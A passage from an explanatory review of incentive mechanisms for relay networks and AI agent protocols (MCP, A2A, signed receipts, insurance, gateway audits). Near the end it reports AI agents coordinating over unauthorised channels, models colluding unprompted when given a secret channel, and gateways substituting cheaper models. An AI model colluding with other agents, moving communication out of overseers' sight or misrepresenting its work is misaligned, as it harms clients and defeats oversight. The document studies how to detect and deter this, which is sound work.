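Uneven workloads cause another problem. When Félegyházi and colleagues let the number of relays per route vary between one and three, strict tit-for-tat could collapse, because a node that had forwarded more than its share stopped, and others then stopped in response. Every simulation ended with either all the nodes forwarding or none. Full cooperation was certain on the ring only if nodes tolerated forwarding up to 3.6 packets for each of their own that arrived, although routes averaged only two relays. Nodes moving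 across a plane needed much more of this generosity, but the faster the network changed, the less they needed, since no node stayed in a busy spot for long.

All the nodes in these simulations followed the same generous rule. The results show that the rule sustains cooperation among nodes that follow it, but not that a selfish node would choose it. A network can also have too many nodes that always forward. These nodes don't respond to a refusal by refusing in turn, so fewer refusals get back to the node that started them.

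### Reputation when partners keep changing

An agent that remembers how each partner behaved can punish the one that misbehaved. *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed, 2014) studies agents that are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each round pairs neighbouring agents at random, and each agent decides whether to send its partner its current estimate. Sending reduces the sender's utility, and receiving an estimate can improve the receiver's own estimate.

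If the agents keep no records and can't predict how others will react, refusing to send is a dominant strategy, because sending lowers an agent's payoff without changing what it expects to receive. Repeated dealings therefore give an agent a reason to send only if it expects its conduct to influence its partner's.

The reputation protocol creates that expectation. Each agent keeps a score between almost 0 and 1 for every neighbour, and updates it after each meeting:

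new score = r × old score + (1 − r) × (1 if the neighbour shared, 0 if it refused).

The number r sets how long the memory lasts. An agent estimates the chance that a neighbour will share by multiplying the neighbour's score by its own score in the neighbour's records. Sharing now therefore raises the help it expects later. Yu and colleagues show that the agent should then share if

benefit/cost > (1 − wr)/(w(1 − r)) ÷ the neighbour's score.

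With a benefit of 10, a cost of 4 and a neighbour with a perfect score, w must be above 0.4 if only the latest meeting counts (r close to 0), as in the two-agent game. If r is 0.9, w must be above 0.87, because one refusal barely lowers the score. An agent with a good record can then cheat for a while and lose little. A neighbour whose score is 0.4 or less gets no help at any w.

When sending takes a lot of resources, Yu and colleagues find that the protocol produces a better overall result than always sharing, since agents stop sending estimates whose benefit doesn't justify the resources used. However, each agent assumes that its partner, the estimates and the scores will stay the same except for the effect of its own choice. The rule is a best response under that assumption, and whether it calls for sharing depends on the neighbour's score, so sharing isn't a dominant strategy. An agent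 also has to know whether its partner shared. It can tell when the two exchange estimates directly, but a client that gets no reply from a chain doesn't know whose score to lower.

### Co-utility: protocols that enforce themselves

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues call a protocol *co-utile* if helping the others is each participant's best choice, without anyone having to report their preferences. They stress that this is possible only for certain kinds of utility. In their example, people want to hide their interests from a search engine, so Alice can ask Bob to submit a query for her. Bob agrees if the query makes his own search history more varied, and so less revealing. If he has submitted three queries about football and one about cooking, he will accept a cooking query and turn down another about football.

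Bob forwards the cooking query because he benefits from submitting it, whatever anybody else does. The theorem about untraceable failures doesn't apply, because it assumes that an agent loses something by forwarding. But Bob benefits as soon as he submits the query, and the model treats submitting it and returning the answer as one action. If he could submit the query without returning the answer, Alice would depend on his goodwill to get it.

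Paid work is harder to fit into this scheme, as an outsourcing protocol shows. In *Circuit-Free General-Purpose Multi-Party Computation via Co-Utile Unlinkable Outsourcing* (Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón, 2021), clients send computations to workers through a chain of relays that hides the client's identity. Peers work for reputation, so nobody needs to be paid. A peer with a low reputation struggles to find workers and relays when it becomes a client.

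The protocol still needs a good deal of proof:

- Each client gives the same job to several workers, accepts the most common answer, and marks down any worker that gave a different one.
- The client rewards only the first relay in the chain. The relays don't know which of them is first, so each has some hope of a reward.
- The client needs a signed receipt from that relay to show that it gave the reward. It presents the receipt to *accountability managers*, randomly assigned peers that keep the scores.

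Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón describe reputation as the "currency" of the system and suggest converting it into payments if the work is expensive. The scheme therefore replaces money with another reward. Forwarding isn't a dominant strategy either, because the first relay gets its reward only if the later relays and the worker return an answer, as with payment on delivery. The accountability managers have even less incentive, because each would do all of its own record-keeping while everyone shares the benefit of a fair system.

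Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón argue that reputation becomes unnecessary if all the peers want the same result, such as the correct count of a vote. That is plausible if counting takes no effort. Otherwise, a voter among many can leave the counting to the others, since its own answer will rarely change which result has the majority.

A simulation tested the protocol on 100 peers, a fifth of them malicious. In the last 100 of 250 rounds, clients with high reputations always got correct answers, while those with low reputations got them less than 20% of the time on average. Honesty brought better service, but the simulation fixed each peer's behaviour in advance, so it doesn't show that selfish peers would have chosen to be honest after considering the effort involved.

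### Lost messages, new names and last rounds

All these arrangements work less well when the network loses messages, because a loss looks like a refusal. Suppose A and B play tit-for-tat and the network loses one forwarded task in ten. Each loss causes a refusal, which causes another, and nothing restarts cooperation. Each agent's chance of forwarding a task falls by a tenth every round, to 35% after ten rounds.

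Agents can prevent this by forgiving some failures, but if w is 0.9, an agent that forgives more than about 45% of them makes it profitable for its partner to refuse every time. If both forgive 45%, each ends up forwarding about 89% of the time. In a longer chain, agents may also blame the wrong relay. The nodes on the ring can't tell who dropped their packets, so they drop the next packet that arrives, whoever sent it.

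An agent can also use a false identity to escape a bad record, as well as to collect several rewards in one chain. In Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón's simulation, every peer started with a reputation of 0.01, and the malicious peers finished between 0.006 and 0.008. If newcomers had also started at 0.01, those peers would have gained by leaving and rejoining under new names. The paper leaves open what reputation newcomers should start with.

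Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a remedy in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Suppose w is 0.9 in the two-agent game, so an agent in a lasting partnership expects a total of 60. If it refuses once and finds a new partner who treats it well from the start, it expects 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, more than it would get by staying honest. If newcomers must first forward one task for nothing, a new partnership is worth only −4 + 0.9 × 60 = 50. Cheating then yields 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, which is less than the 60 from staying honest.

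Honest newcomers face the same dues, which reduces cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than the one with dues in a large population whose members meet at random, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes.

Finally, the agents must not know which round will be the last. If A and B know that they will meet exactly ten times, refusing in round ten saves each of them 4 and has no later consequences, so both refuse. Refusing in round nine then loses them nothing in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This backward induction depends on what each agent believes about the other. If A thinks there is at least a 40% chance that B runs default software that returns favours to the end, and A values rounds nine and ten equally, A still does better by forwarding in round nine. It refuses in round ten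 unless somebody pays it to forward.

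## What happens when agents collude or malfunction?

Dominance and Nash equilibrium rule out only gains from one agent deviating alone, and both assume that the designer knows what that agent wants. A protocol that satisfies either condition can still fail if two relays deviate together, or if a relay is broken or wants something other than payment minus cost.

### Two relays against one client

In the network used earlier to explain VCG payments, the cheapest path costs the client 4, relay A 1 and relay B 4, and the only other path costs 12. A receives 4 and B receives 7. If A claims a cost of 0 instead of 1, its own payment stays at 4, but B's rises to 12 − (4 + 0) = 8. The pair gains 1, which B can share with A, although neither could have gained by lying alone.

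If B also claims 0, A's payment rises to 8 too.

| Claims | A receives | B receives | Joint profit after costs of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claims 1, B claims 4 (the truth) | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| A claims 0, B claims 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| A claims 0, B claims 0 | 8 | 8 | 11 |

In the last row, both relays do better than they would by telling the truth, so neither has to pay the other to take part. They don't need to enforce the agreement either, because A gets 8 whether it claims 0 or 1, whereas a member of a price-fixing cartel can usually profit by undercutting the others. Both claiming 0 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is both telling the truth.

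The client now spends 20 on a delivery that the other path could make at a cost of 12. Collusion can also send the job down the more expensive path. If the other path cost 8, it would win when everyone claimed honestly, because A and B's path really costs 9. But if A and B both claim 0, their path seems to cost 4 and wins. Each of them then receives 4, and they make a joint profit of 3.

If the client knows that A and B have the same owner, it can treat them as a single relay with a cost of 5. The VCG payment for the pair is then 12 − 4 = 8, and truthful reporting is again a dominant strategy for the owner. The client spends 12 in total, less than the 15 it would spend if A and B had separate, honest owners. But the owner's profit is 3, compared with 11 if it poses as two separate owners who each report a cost of 0, so it has a strong reason to hide the connection.

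Collusion also weakens receipts. If forwarding costs 4, a fee F and a penalty L that add up to 4 are enough to deter a relay that acts alone. But A can drop the task and have B sign for it anyway. A still collects its fee, while B loses its fee and pays the penalty because the specialist won't sign for a task that never came. Together they save 8 in forwarding costs, so F + L must be at least 8 to deter them. For m colluding relays in a row, F + L must be at least 4m, because they skip m forwarding jobs and lack only one receipt.

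Payment on delivery holds up better against collusion because A and B earn nothing unless the result arrives, so they do best as a pair by forwarding it. If they have the same owner, A also has less reason to doubt B.

### Planning for broken participants

Some incentive schemes work only if everybody is selfish. *BAR Gossip* (Li, Clement and colleagues, 2006) describes a file-sharing system called FOX that gives all its users the best possible download time if they are all selfish. Users cooperate because they fear that the system would otherwise collapse, so a single faulty machine, which does not respond to that incentive, can bring it down.

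Traditional research on fault tolerance has the opposite weakness. It treats every departure from the protocol as a fault and assumes that faults are limited in number, but there is no such limit if every participant can gain by cheating. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, combine the two approaches by dividing participants into three classes:

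- *Byzantine* participants may do anything, because they are broken, under an attacker's control, or pursuing aims that the designer doesn't know.
- *Altruistic* participants follow the protocol even when they would gain by breaking it.
- *Rational* participants break the protocol only when this increases their own utility, which the designer knows.

Aiyer and colleagues assume that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n participants are Byzantine and that the rest are rational, without relying on any altruists. They also assume that each rational participant is cautious and plans for the largest possible number of Byzantine participants, who act in whatever way would hurt it most.

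They used this model to build a backup service whose members store pieces of one another's files. A member that accepts a piece signs a receipt. If it later returns the wrong data, its two signed messages prove that it misbehaved, and the others expel it. A member that doesn't respond leaves no such proof, so the members jointly run a program that acts as a trusted witness. If a request goes through the witness and no answer arrives in time, the witness has a record of the failure.

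Sending everything through the witness would be slow, so members normally deal with each other directly. The requester first registers a short summary with the witness and commits to sending the full request through the witness if it gets no answer. Answering through the witness takes more work than answering directly, so a rational member answers the direct request.

The service also removes small temptations to lie. For example, a member might try to avoid the work of passing on another's proposal by falsely reporting that it came too late. The protocol makes this report as long as the longest possible proposal, so lying saves no work.

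In tests, the service backed up 100 MB to ten machines in under four minutes and could recover it if three of them failed. But Aiyer and colleagues prove only that no rational member gains by deviating alone, and they count colluders as Byzantine. A group of 23 can tolerate seven Byzantine members, so the guarantee no longer holds if eight collude.

### How much collusion a video stream survived

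Li and colleagues applied the BAR model to live video. A broadcaster sends each piece of the stream to a few randomly chosen viewers, who then trade pieces one for one. A calculation both sides can check determines who trades with whom, so viewers can't look for more generous partners. Partners first swap encrypted pieces, then the decryption keys.

Either partner could still withhold its key, which is the fair-exchange problem again. Li and colleagues settle for a "fair enough" exchange without a trusted third party. A viewer still waiting for a key keeps requesting it, and handling these requests soon takes more of its partner's resources than withholding the key saved.

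When all the viewers were selfish but acted alone, more than 99% of the pieces arrived on time. The figure stayed above 95% when up to 40% of viewers colluded and the rest followed the protocol. When half colluded, it fell to 93%, which Li and colleagues describe as unusable. They also report just over 93% with 20% Byzantine viewers and count that as a success, although it is barely above the level they call unusable.

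The colluders in these simulations gave one another every new piece without asking for anything in return, so they had less reason to trade with outsiders, but they didn't attack anybody. They also stayed out of a second protocol that helps viewers who have fallen behind. A lone viewer that stayed out would miss at least one piece in 48% of rounds, compared with 0.5% if it took part, but the colluders could rely on one another instead. Li and colleagues tested only this form of collusion and leave provable guarantees against collusion to future work.

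### Tolerating k colluders and t arbitrary agents

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines a kind of equilibrium that covers both collusion and malfunction. An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no member of a coalition of up to k agents can gain when they deviate together. A Nash equilibrium is the case where k = 1. The condition fails even if only one member gains, because that member might control the others or pay them to help. Truthful claims in the VCG example are not 2-resilient, since B gains when A claims 0.

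An equilibrium is *t-immune* if no group of up to t agents can make anyone else worse off. In the two-relay chain with payment on delivery, forwarding is 2-resilient, because A and B would each lose 6 if they agreed to drop the task. But it isn't 1-immune, because A gets −4 instead of 6 if B's server crashes.

A *(k,t)-robust* equilibrium combines the two. Take any coalition C of up to k agents and any separate group T of up to t agents. Whatever T does, each member i of C must do at least as well by following the protocol as it would if C deviated:

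uᵢ(C follows, T does anything) ≥ uᵢ(C deviates, T does the same thing),

where everybody else follows the protocol in both cases.

When k = 1 and t = n − 1, this inequality is the definition of a dominant strategy. A dominant strategy is therefore A's best choice however many other agents malfunction, but a coalition of two may gain by deviating from it. Another agent's malfunction can also still reduce A's profit. If B wrongly claims a cost of 8 in the VCG example, the path seems to cost 13, and an honest A loses a job that would have earned it 3.

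Some protocols can withstand very large coalitions. Abraham and colleagues consider agents that each hold part of a secret, which they can read only by combining all the parts. Each agent wants to learn the secret but may prefer that others don't. If the agents exchanged their parts directly, a coalition could collect the other agents' parts and withhold its own.

A trusted mediator prevents this by dealing new parts in every round. The parts combine into the secret with probability α and into a blank otherwise. Nobody can tell which before combining them, and the exchange ends for good if anybody withholds a part. Suppose the secret is worth 6 to each agent if everybody learns it, and 10 to each member of a coalition that keeps it to itself. If a coalition withholds its parts, each member gets 10 with probability α and nothing otherwise, so the members can't gain by withholding as long as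 α is at most 0.6. This holds even if the coalition includes every agent but one.

The designer has to know these values to choose α. If keeping the secret within the coalition were worth 100, α could be at most 0.06, and the exchange would take about 17 rounds on average.

### How many agents can replace a trusted centre?

Shneidman and Parkes left open whether the networks in their routing scheme could run its trusted bank themselves. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) studies the general version of this problem, asking how many agents it takes to replace a mediator with messages among themselves while keeping an equilibrium (k,t)-robust. The number depends on what else the agents have. The last column gives the smallest group that can tolerate two colluders and one agent that behaves arbitrarily.

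| What the agents have | Condition | Smallest n for k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels between every pair | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |
| Private channels, known utilities and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| A way to broadcast to everybody | n > 2k + 2t | 7 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 6 |
| Cryptography and a trusted system of public keys | n > k + t | 4 |

A punishment is a way of acting that leaves every agent worse off than the equilibrium would, even if k + t agents refuse to join in. The guarantee in the last three rows is slightly weaker, because an agent may still gain a tiny amount by deviating. For the first four rows, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern prove that smaller groups can't replace every mediator, although they can replace some.

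These numbers assume that messages arrive on a known schedule. If messages can take any length of time, the first condition becomes n > 4k + 4t, which requires 13 agents instead of 10, according to *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018). Ten agents are still enough if they accept a small probability of error.

A relay chain doesn't meet the conditions in the table, because the agents at its two ends may be able to communicate only through the relays. Replacing the mediator can't make an equilibrium more robust than it was with the mediator. A and B could profit by claiming 0 in a VCG auction with a trusted auctioneer, so they could still do so if the agents ran the auction among themselves.

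### When many agents are one party

Tolerating two colluding agents is of little use if one person runs dozens. The social network Moltbook had about 88 agents per person. To tolerate one such person, an equilibrium needs k = 88, and the first condition in the table then requires at least 265 agents, even if none of them malfunctions (t = 0). If everyone had 88 agents, that would take at least four people. In general, when t = 0, the condition requires each coalition to control less than a third of the agents.

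Copies of one model might act together even if they have different owners. The test for a Nash equilibrium changes A's behavior while holding B's fixed. But if A and B run the same model with similar instructions, any reasoning that leads A to claim 0 may lead B to do the same, without any message between them. This is a reason to consider them a possible coalition, though each may instead follow its owner's instructions and compete with the other.

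Shared faults are a simpler problem. Suppose each member of a group of 23 has a 5% chance of malfunctioning. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than seven members fail is about 1 in 100,000. If all 23 run the same model and fail on the same inputs, the chance is 5%. A designer who assumed independent failures when choosing t would greatly underestimate the risk.

Agents can coordinate over channels nobody authorised. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents did this in a July 2026 hacking incident. *Who Else Is In?* (2026), a paper on how agents begin to collude, cites METR's investigation.

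*COLOSSEUM* (2026) tests whether language-model agents working on a joint task form coalitions that pursue other goals at the group's expense. When given a secret channel, most of the models tested tended to collude without being told to. However, agents often planned in their messages to collude and then didn't carry out the plan. A client that counted suspicious messages would therefore overestimate how often collusion does harm, so it also needs to check what the agents did.

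## Which of these conditions do deployed AI agent systems meet?

When the restaurant's manager agent looks for an urgent ingredient, it may hand the task to a supplier's agent over A2A. The supplier's agent can then look up prices over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI agents to tools and data. Both standards define how to send a task and report on its progress, but neither includes a way to pay a relay or to give the client evidence of the relay's work that the relay can't invent and the next agent can't withhold.

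### What MCP records about a task

The version of MCP in force in late 2026 dates from 28 July. In November, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced changes to how they plan later versions (*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). By then, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 700 million times a month, according to Anthropic figures in ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026).

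Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to carry an ID and every answer to repeat it. An answer contains either an error or a result, and the server labels each result to show whether it is complete or the server needs more input. If relay A makes up a shortlist and labels it complete, the message looks the same as one with a real shortlist.

Both sides may also state their names and software versions, but MCP doesn't verify them, and developers are not supposed to base security decisions on them. Access tokens identify a client more reliably, though Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes them optional. A token shows a server that the client has permission to use that server. Each token works for only one server, which must not pass it on. This rule stops the supplier's agent from using the restaurant's token elsewhere, but it also means the price-list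 server can't learn from the token which restaurant started the task. A token is also evidence only about the sender of a request, not about what the receiver did next.

For attribution, the most useful part of MCP is *tracing*, in which every participant labels its records of a job with the same number. The July version standardizes the names of the fields that carry this number. A monitoring system can then combine the records into a single tree that follows a call from the client through the first server to whatever that server calls next, according to the release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This helps engineers find faults in their own systems, but it is weak evidence between strangers because the fields are optional and contain identifiers rather than signatures. Each participant also writes its own records, so B can leave its record out and A can write one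 for a call it never made.

A dropped task can also look like a network fault. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol let a client resume a broken connection and recover the messages it had missed, but the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this feature as removed. If the connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client now has to send the request again under a new ID. It can't tell whether the network failed or A cut the connection and dropped the task.

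For long jobs, an optional extension called Tasks lets the server immediately return a reference that the client can use to check progress. Anthropic made the extension generally available to individual subscribers of its Claude assistant in November 2026, according to ITmedia. The progress reports come from the server that accepted the job, so they don't independently show whether it passed any of the work on. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and messaging between agents among the priorities for future releases.

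### What A2A adds

In A2A, the receiver is an independent agent rather than a tool, so its position is closer to a relay's. Version 1.0 standardises four objects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent card describes an agent and how to reach it. A task has an ID, a state and a history. Messages carry communication about the task, and artifacts are the task's outputs.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the client can receive live updates on a task or have the remote agent send notifications to an address the client provides. It can also request a list of its tasks, which the Agentic AI Foundation considers an important addition because a client that lost its task IDs used to lose the work too. The list covers only tasks the client is authorised to see, so the restaurant can look up the task it gave to A, but not necessarily the one A gave to B.

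*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that an agent's publisher may sign its card, and that clients should then verify the signature. A valid signature from a recognised signer shows who vouches for the card and that nobody has changed it since. The Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". Even a valid signature covers only the card, not the tasks and results the agent sends later, and it doesn't show that the agent can do what its card claims.

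Through these standards, the client learns about A's work only from A, except for traces, which B can withhold. A can therefore produce the same record whether or not it forwards the task, so the impossibility argument applies. Payment on delivery can still make forwarding an equilibrium, but the client has to arrange the payment separately. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) mentions AP2 and x402 as proposed payment protocols for agents.

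### Who signs the receipt

A common receipt format would let agents from different companies exchange evidence. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, an unfinished proposal circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft is an independent submission intended to inform rather than to set a standard, and it expires on 21 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it. Software that implements the format already exists.

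Each receipt names the agent that made a call, the party that delegated the work, and the tool, which may be another agent. It records how long the call took and whether it succeeded. It also contains hashes of the input and output, so anyone with the originals can check them against the receipt.

The agent that makes the call signs the receipt, so in the relay chain A would sign a record of its own call to B. B can't suppress this receipt, because B doesn't have to sign anything. But A can sign the same receipt without calling B. A then gets credit with probability 1 whether or not it forwards the task, so the receipt can't make forwarding dominant.

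The client can add its own signature, which stops A from inventing receipts for jobs the client never gave it. For a job the client did give A, the client learns nothing new from the receipt, because A wrote the record. As xkumakichi acknowledges, the client's signature shows that the client accepts the record of the delegation, not that it saw the result or checked whether the call succeeded. A call counts as successful if it meets A's own criterion. The client may refuse to sign, and A can then publish the receipt with only its own signature.

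The draft also describes designs in which the signer is either the service that receives the call or a mediator between the agent and the tool. These designs have different strengths and weaknesses.

| Who signs | Can B suppress the receipt? | Can A invent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | No | Yes |
| A and the client | No | Yes, for any job the client gave it |
| B | Yes | Only if B colludes |
| A mediator between A and B | No | Only if the mediator colludes |

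Only the mediator provides the evidence that dominance requires, and only if A's traffic must pass through it. The July version of MCP makes this role easier to fill. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each web request now carries the operation and tool name in its headers, so a gateway can route and count calls without reading their contents. A gateway that neither A nor B controls could use these headers to confirm that A called B, but it would have to read the contents to tell whether A sent the real task.

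B can withhold its receipt, but if B provides one, the client can also use the receipt's hash of B's output to tell whether A changed that output before passing it on. As with other signatures, this helps only if A was supposed to pass the output on unchanged.

The format has no penalty for a bad receipt, because xkumakichi leaves scoring and payment to whoever uses it. xkumakichi suggests in the draft that a payment system could require an agent to show a set of recent receipts before making a payment. An owner with two agents could produce such a set by having one delegate imaginary jobs to the other and both sign the receipts. xkumakichi found in public data from the existing software that one caller can dominate a score, and recommends recording how many different callers contributed to it. But that count is of little use if several callers have the same owner.

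### Insurers that put up a stake

An agent that relays work but has little money can't credibly promise to pay a large penalty. Hu and Chen propose that an insurer deposit the money on its behalf. The agent pays the insurer a premium and may also put up a deductible, which the insurer keeps if the agent misbehaves. A client that suffers a loss files a claim. If the insurer rejects it, the client can escalate. The client and the insurer then each post a bond, and a verifier decides who is right.

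Hu and Chen prove that this game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the agent is honest and the insurer pays only valid claims. The proof requires three conditions:

- The insurer's stake is at least as large as the client's loss.
- The agent's deductible plus the value of its future business is larger than its gain from misbehaving.
- Escalating a valid claim is worthwhile for the client.

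Suppose that A gains 100 by misbehaving and the client loses 500. The insurer has to stake at least 500, but this money compensates the client and doesn't deter A. If A pays a deductible of 20, it must also stand to lose future business worth more than 80 to be deterred. If A can return under a new name and buy another policy, it may lose little more than the 20. The insurer therefore has to vet its customers, and it has good reason to because its own money is at risk.

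The verifier in this model never makes a mistake. If it caught only half of all misbehaviour, the deductible and future business together would have to be worth more than 200. The client also has to notice its loss, which it may not do if A's made-up shortlist looks plausible.

Hu and Chen's condition for escalating a claim, 2L + B > F, contains an error, where L is the loss, B the bond and F the verifier's fee. Their calculation subtracts the original loss if the client drops the claim but not if it escalates. Subtracting it in both cases gives L + B > F. With a loss of 500, a bond of 100 and a fee of 800, their condition holds, but the client ends up 700 worse off by escalating and 500 worse off by dropping the claim, so the insurer could safely reject valid claims. Here the winner pays the fee, as in their proof. If the loser pays, as in their description of the mechanism, the client should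 always escalate a valid claim.

The proposal handles evidence better. In return for coverage, A lets the insurer read its private logs, which trusted hardware in A's machine can protect. If the hardware records what A sends, B can't hide it by staying silent. Hu and Chen acknowledge that such hardware has known weaknesses and that insurers might collude with the agents they cover. They describe their scheme as a design pattern rather than a complete protocol, and leave measuring whether insurance changes how often agents misbehave to future work.

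### Budgets and coalitions

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) deals mainly with agents that use too many resources. It begins with a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. It proposes a formal contract that specifies the agent's input, output, permitted tools, budget, time limit, success criteria, and the conditions that end the contract. The budget might be 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to other services, and $5. An agent that delegates part of a job can't give away more than its own budget.

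In Ye and Tan's experiments, these contracts cut token use in repetitive workflows by 90%, and no agent delegated more than it had. All eight agent frameworks they compared could limit steps and running time, but none had cost budgets or formal success criteria.

A budget limits what the client can lose but doesn't deter a relay from dropping a task. If the agent exceeds a limit, the contract ends but the agent pays no fine. If B stays silent, A's contract times out whether or not A forwarded the task, so B can still hide what A did.

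The success criteria may also leave room for careless work. Each criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a set threshold. For example, if delivery counts for 0.5, the correct format for 0.3 and checking the sources for 0.2, the agent can reach a threshold of 0.8 without checking the sources.

*Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proposes a layer above MCP that decides which agents should work together. A computer with a task searches its neighbours first, then their neighbours, until it finds a group that has the necessary skills and whose reward covers its costs. If several groups qualify, it chooses the one that needs the least total effort.

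Yang and Zhu call the result incentive compatible, but because they consider only one task at a time, this means only that no member would be better off staying out. A relay with a fee of 10 and a cost of 4 passes this test because it makes a profit of 6, even though it could make 10 by taking the fee and skipping the work. The proposal also assumes costs are known, much as IEMAS does, and doesn't include receipts or penalties.

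The method may also be hard to scale because it considers every possible group in the neighbourhood, and twenty candidates can form more than a million groups. Yang and Zhu illustrate the framework with a healthcare case study.

### What audits of model gateways imply

Lin, Wan and colleagues used a classifier that recognised 97% of official GPT-5 answers but only 13% of one gateway's. If it recognises genuine GPT-5 answers equally well from either source, at most 0.13/0.97, or about 13%, of that gateway's answers came from GPT-5.

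A test this accurate could be a strong deterrent. Suppose a gateway gets its fee only for answers that the classifier recognises. An honest gateway would be paid for 97% of its answers, and a gateway with the same mix of answers as the suspicious one would be paid for 13%, a gap of 0.84. If cheating this way saved 3 per answer, a fee of 3.57 (3 ÷ 0.84) would be enough to deter it. The honest gateway would lose 3% of its fees to false alarms, so it would need a slightly higher price.

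The gap could be smaller in practice, because a gateway might use a substitute that writes more like GPT-5, and the classifier might do worse on a customer's ordinary requests than on the auditors' questions. It would also shrink if the gateway replaced only some of its answers. If it replaced a tenth of them with that same mix, the classifier would fail to recognise about 34 answers in 300, compared with 9 from an honest gateway. A customer could notice this difference but couldn't be sure which answers were substitutes.

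A customer can use simple arithmetic to detect an overcharge like the one Lin and colleagues found, but only if the gateway reports usage honestly.

An audit of ten gateways and the single match in *Real Money, Fake Models* are too little evidence to show how common substitution is across the market.

Outside auditors can publish what they find, but they can't withhold a gateway's fee. The gateway loses money only if customers read the results and leave, and it may lose little if it can reopen under another name. The auditors' evidence is already good enough that a penalty based on it would deter some kinds of substitution, but no such penalty is in place.

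### One owner, firms under contract, and strangers

Oversight is easiest for a company that owns all the agents. Eon, the cloud data company, can make all its agents record their calls, and it can read all the records. Tracing works well here because no outside owner profits from falsifying a record. Ye and Tan's budgets would limit the cost of a runaway agent. The company still has to make sure the agents pursue its goals.

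Separate firms can sign a contract that sets the penalty missing from MCP and A2A. The client doesn't need to know which relay failed if A accepts liability for the whole chain. Suppose A receives 10 if the result arrives and pays 50 if it doesn't. Once A has accepted the task, forwarding is worthwhile if it thinks B will forward with probability at least 4/60, or 6.7%. With payment on delivery alone, the threshold was 40%.

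However, A loses 54 if it forwards the task and B drops it, so A should accept the job only if it thinks there is at least a 90% chance that B will forward. The liability gives A a strong reason to choose reliable partners, which is useful if A knows them better than the client does. But like a fine on the whole chain, it doesn't make forwarding dominant. To make it dominant, the firms could send their traffic through an independent mediator and agree on a penalty for any relay that fails to forward.

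Strangers in an open market have no shared owner and no easily enforced contract. Under A2A, the client may know little about A beyond its card, and one owner can run many agents with different cards. A deposit could replace the legal penalty, but someone trustworthy has to hold it, and the client needs evidence to justify taking it. Hu and Chen propose insurers, and Lin and Zhang propose holding back workers' pay. Until such a scheme is in place, the client can pay on delivery and keep the chain short.

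| Guarantee | What it requires | Where that is met | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding is dominant | Evidence of A's conduct that B can't suppress or reverse, and a large enough fee or penalty | Possible between firms that agree on a mediator and a penalty | MCP and A2A provide neither |
| Forwarding is an equilibrium | Payment on delivery that covers each relay's cost, and relays that expect one another to forward | Firms under contract, and strangers if the client can recognise a good result | Built-in payment, and information about later relays |
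| Stating true costs is dominant | Payments that a relay's own claim doesn't set, relays that know their costs, and no collusion | Theory and simulations | An auction layer, and a way to identify relays with the same owner |
| The client can detect altered messages | The original sender's signature on the content | Signed agent cards, but only for the card itself | Standard signatures on tasks and results |
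| Careless or substituted work doesn't pay | Accurate checks, and a penalty above the gain divided by the chance of detection | Firms that can test samples and withhold payment | Someone to hold deposits in open markets, and proof that checks work across different machines |
| Fake identities gain nothing | A reliable link between each agent and its owner, or rewards that extra names don't increase | One owner, or firms that know one another | Ownership checks in open markets |
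| Repeated dealings sustain forwarding | Lasting identities, a long future together, mutual need, and a way to tell who refused | Pairs of firms that depend on each other regularly | A cost for changing names, and attribution in longer chains |
| The protocol survives collusion and faults | A known limit on how many agents collude or fail together | Groups whose owners and models are known | A way to count owners and detect shared faults among strangers |

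## Do language-model agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

A client with the right evidence can set payments so that relay A earns the most by forwarding, whatever B does. This predicts what A will do only if A's goal stays the same and A works out which action achieves it. A company that runs routers roughly meets both conditions, but a language model may not, because new instructions can change the goal it appears to pursue, and it can miscalculate.

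### Do agents find the best action?

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Albayaydh and Zhao write the rules for bargaining and auctions as A2A message formats and design each agent to send these messages through an MCP tool. They planned to test at least three models from two or more providers, but ran only two Llama models. The paper's sample program passes messages directly between the models, so the results are about the models' choices rather than A2A itself.

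In the auction, three agents have private values for an item, such as 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. In all 30 trials with each model, the agent with the highest value won. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B bid its exact value only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

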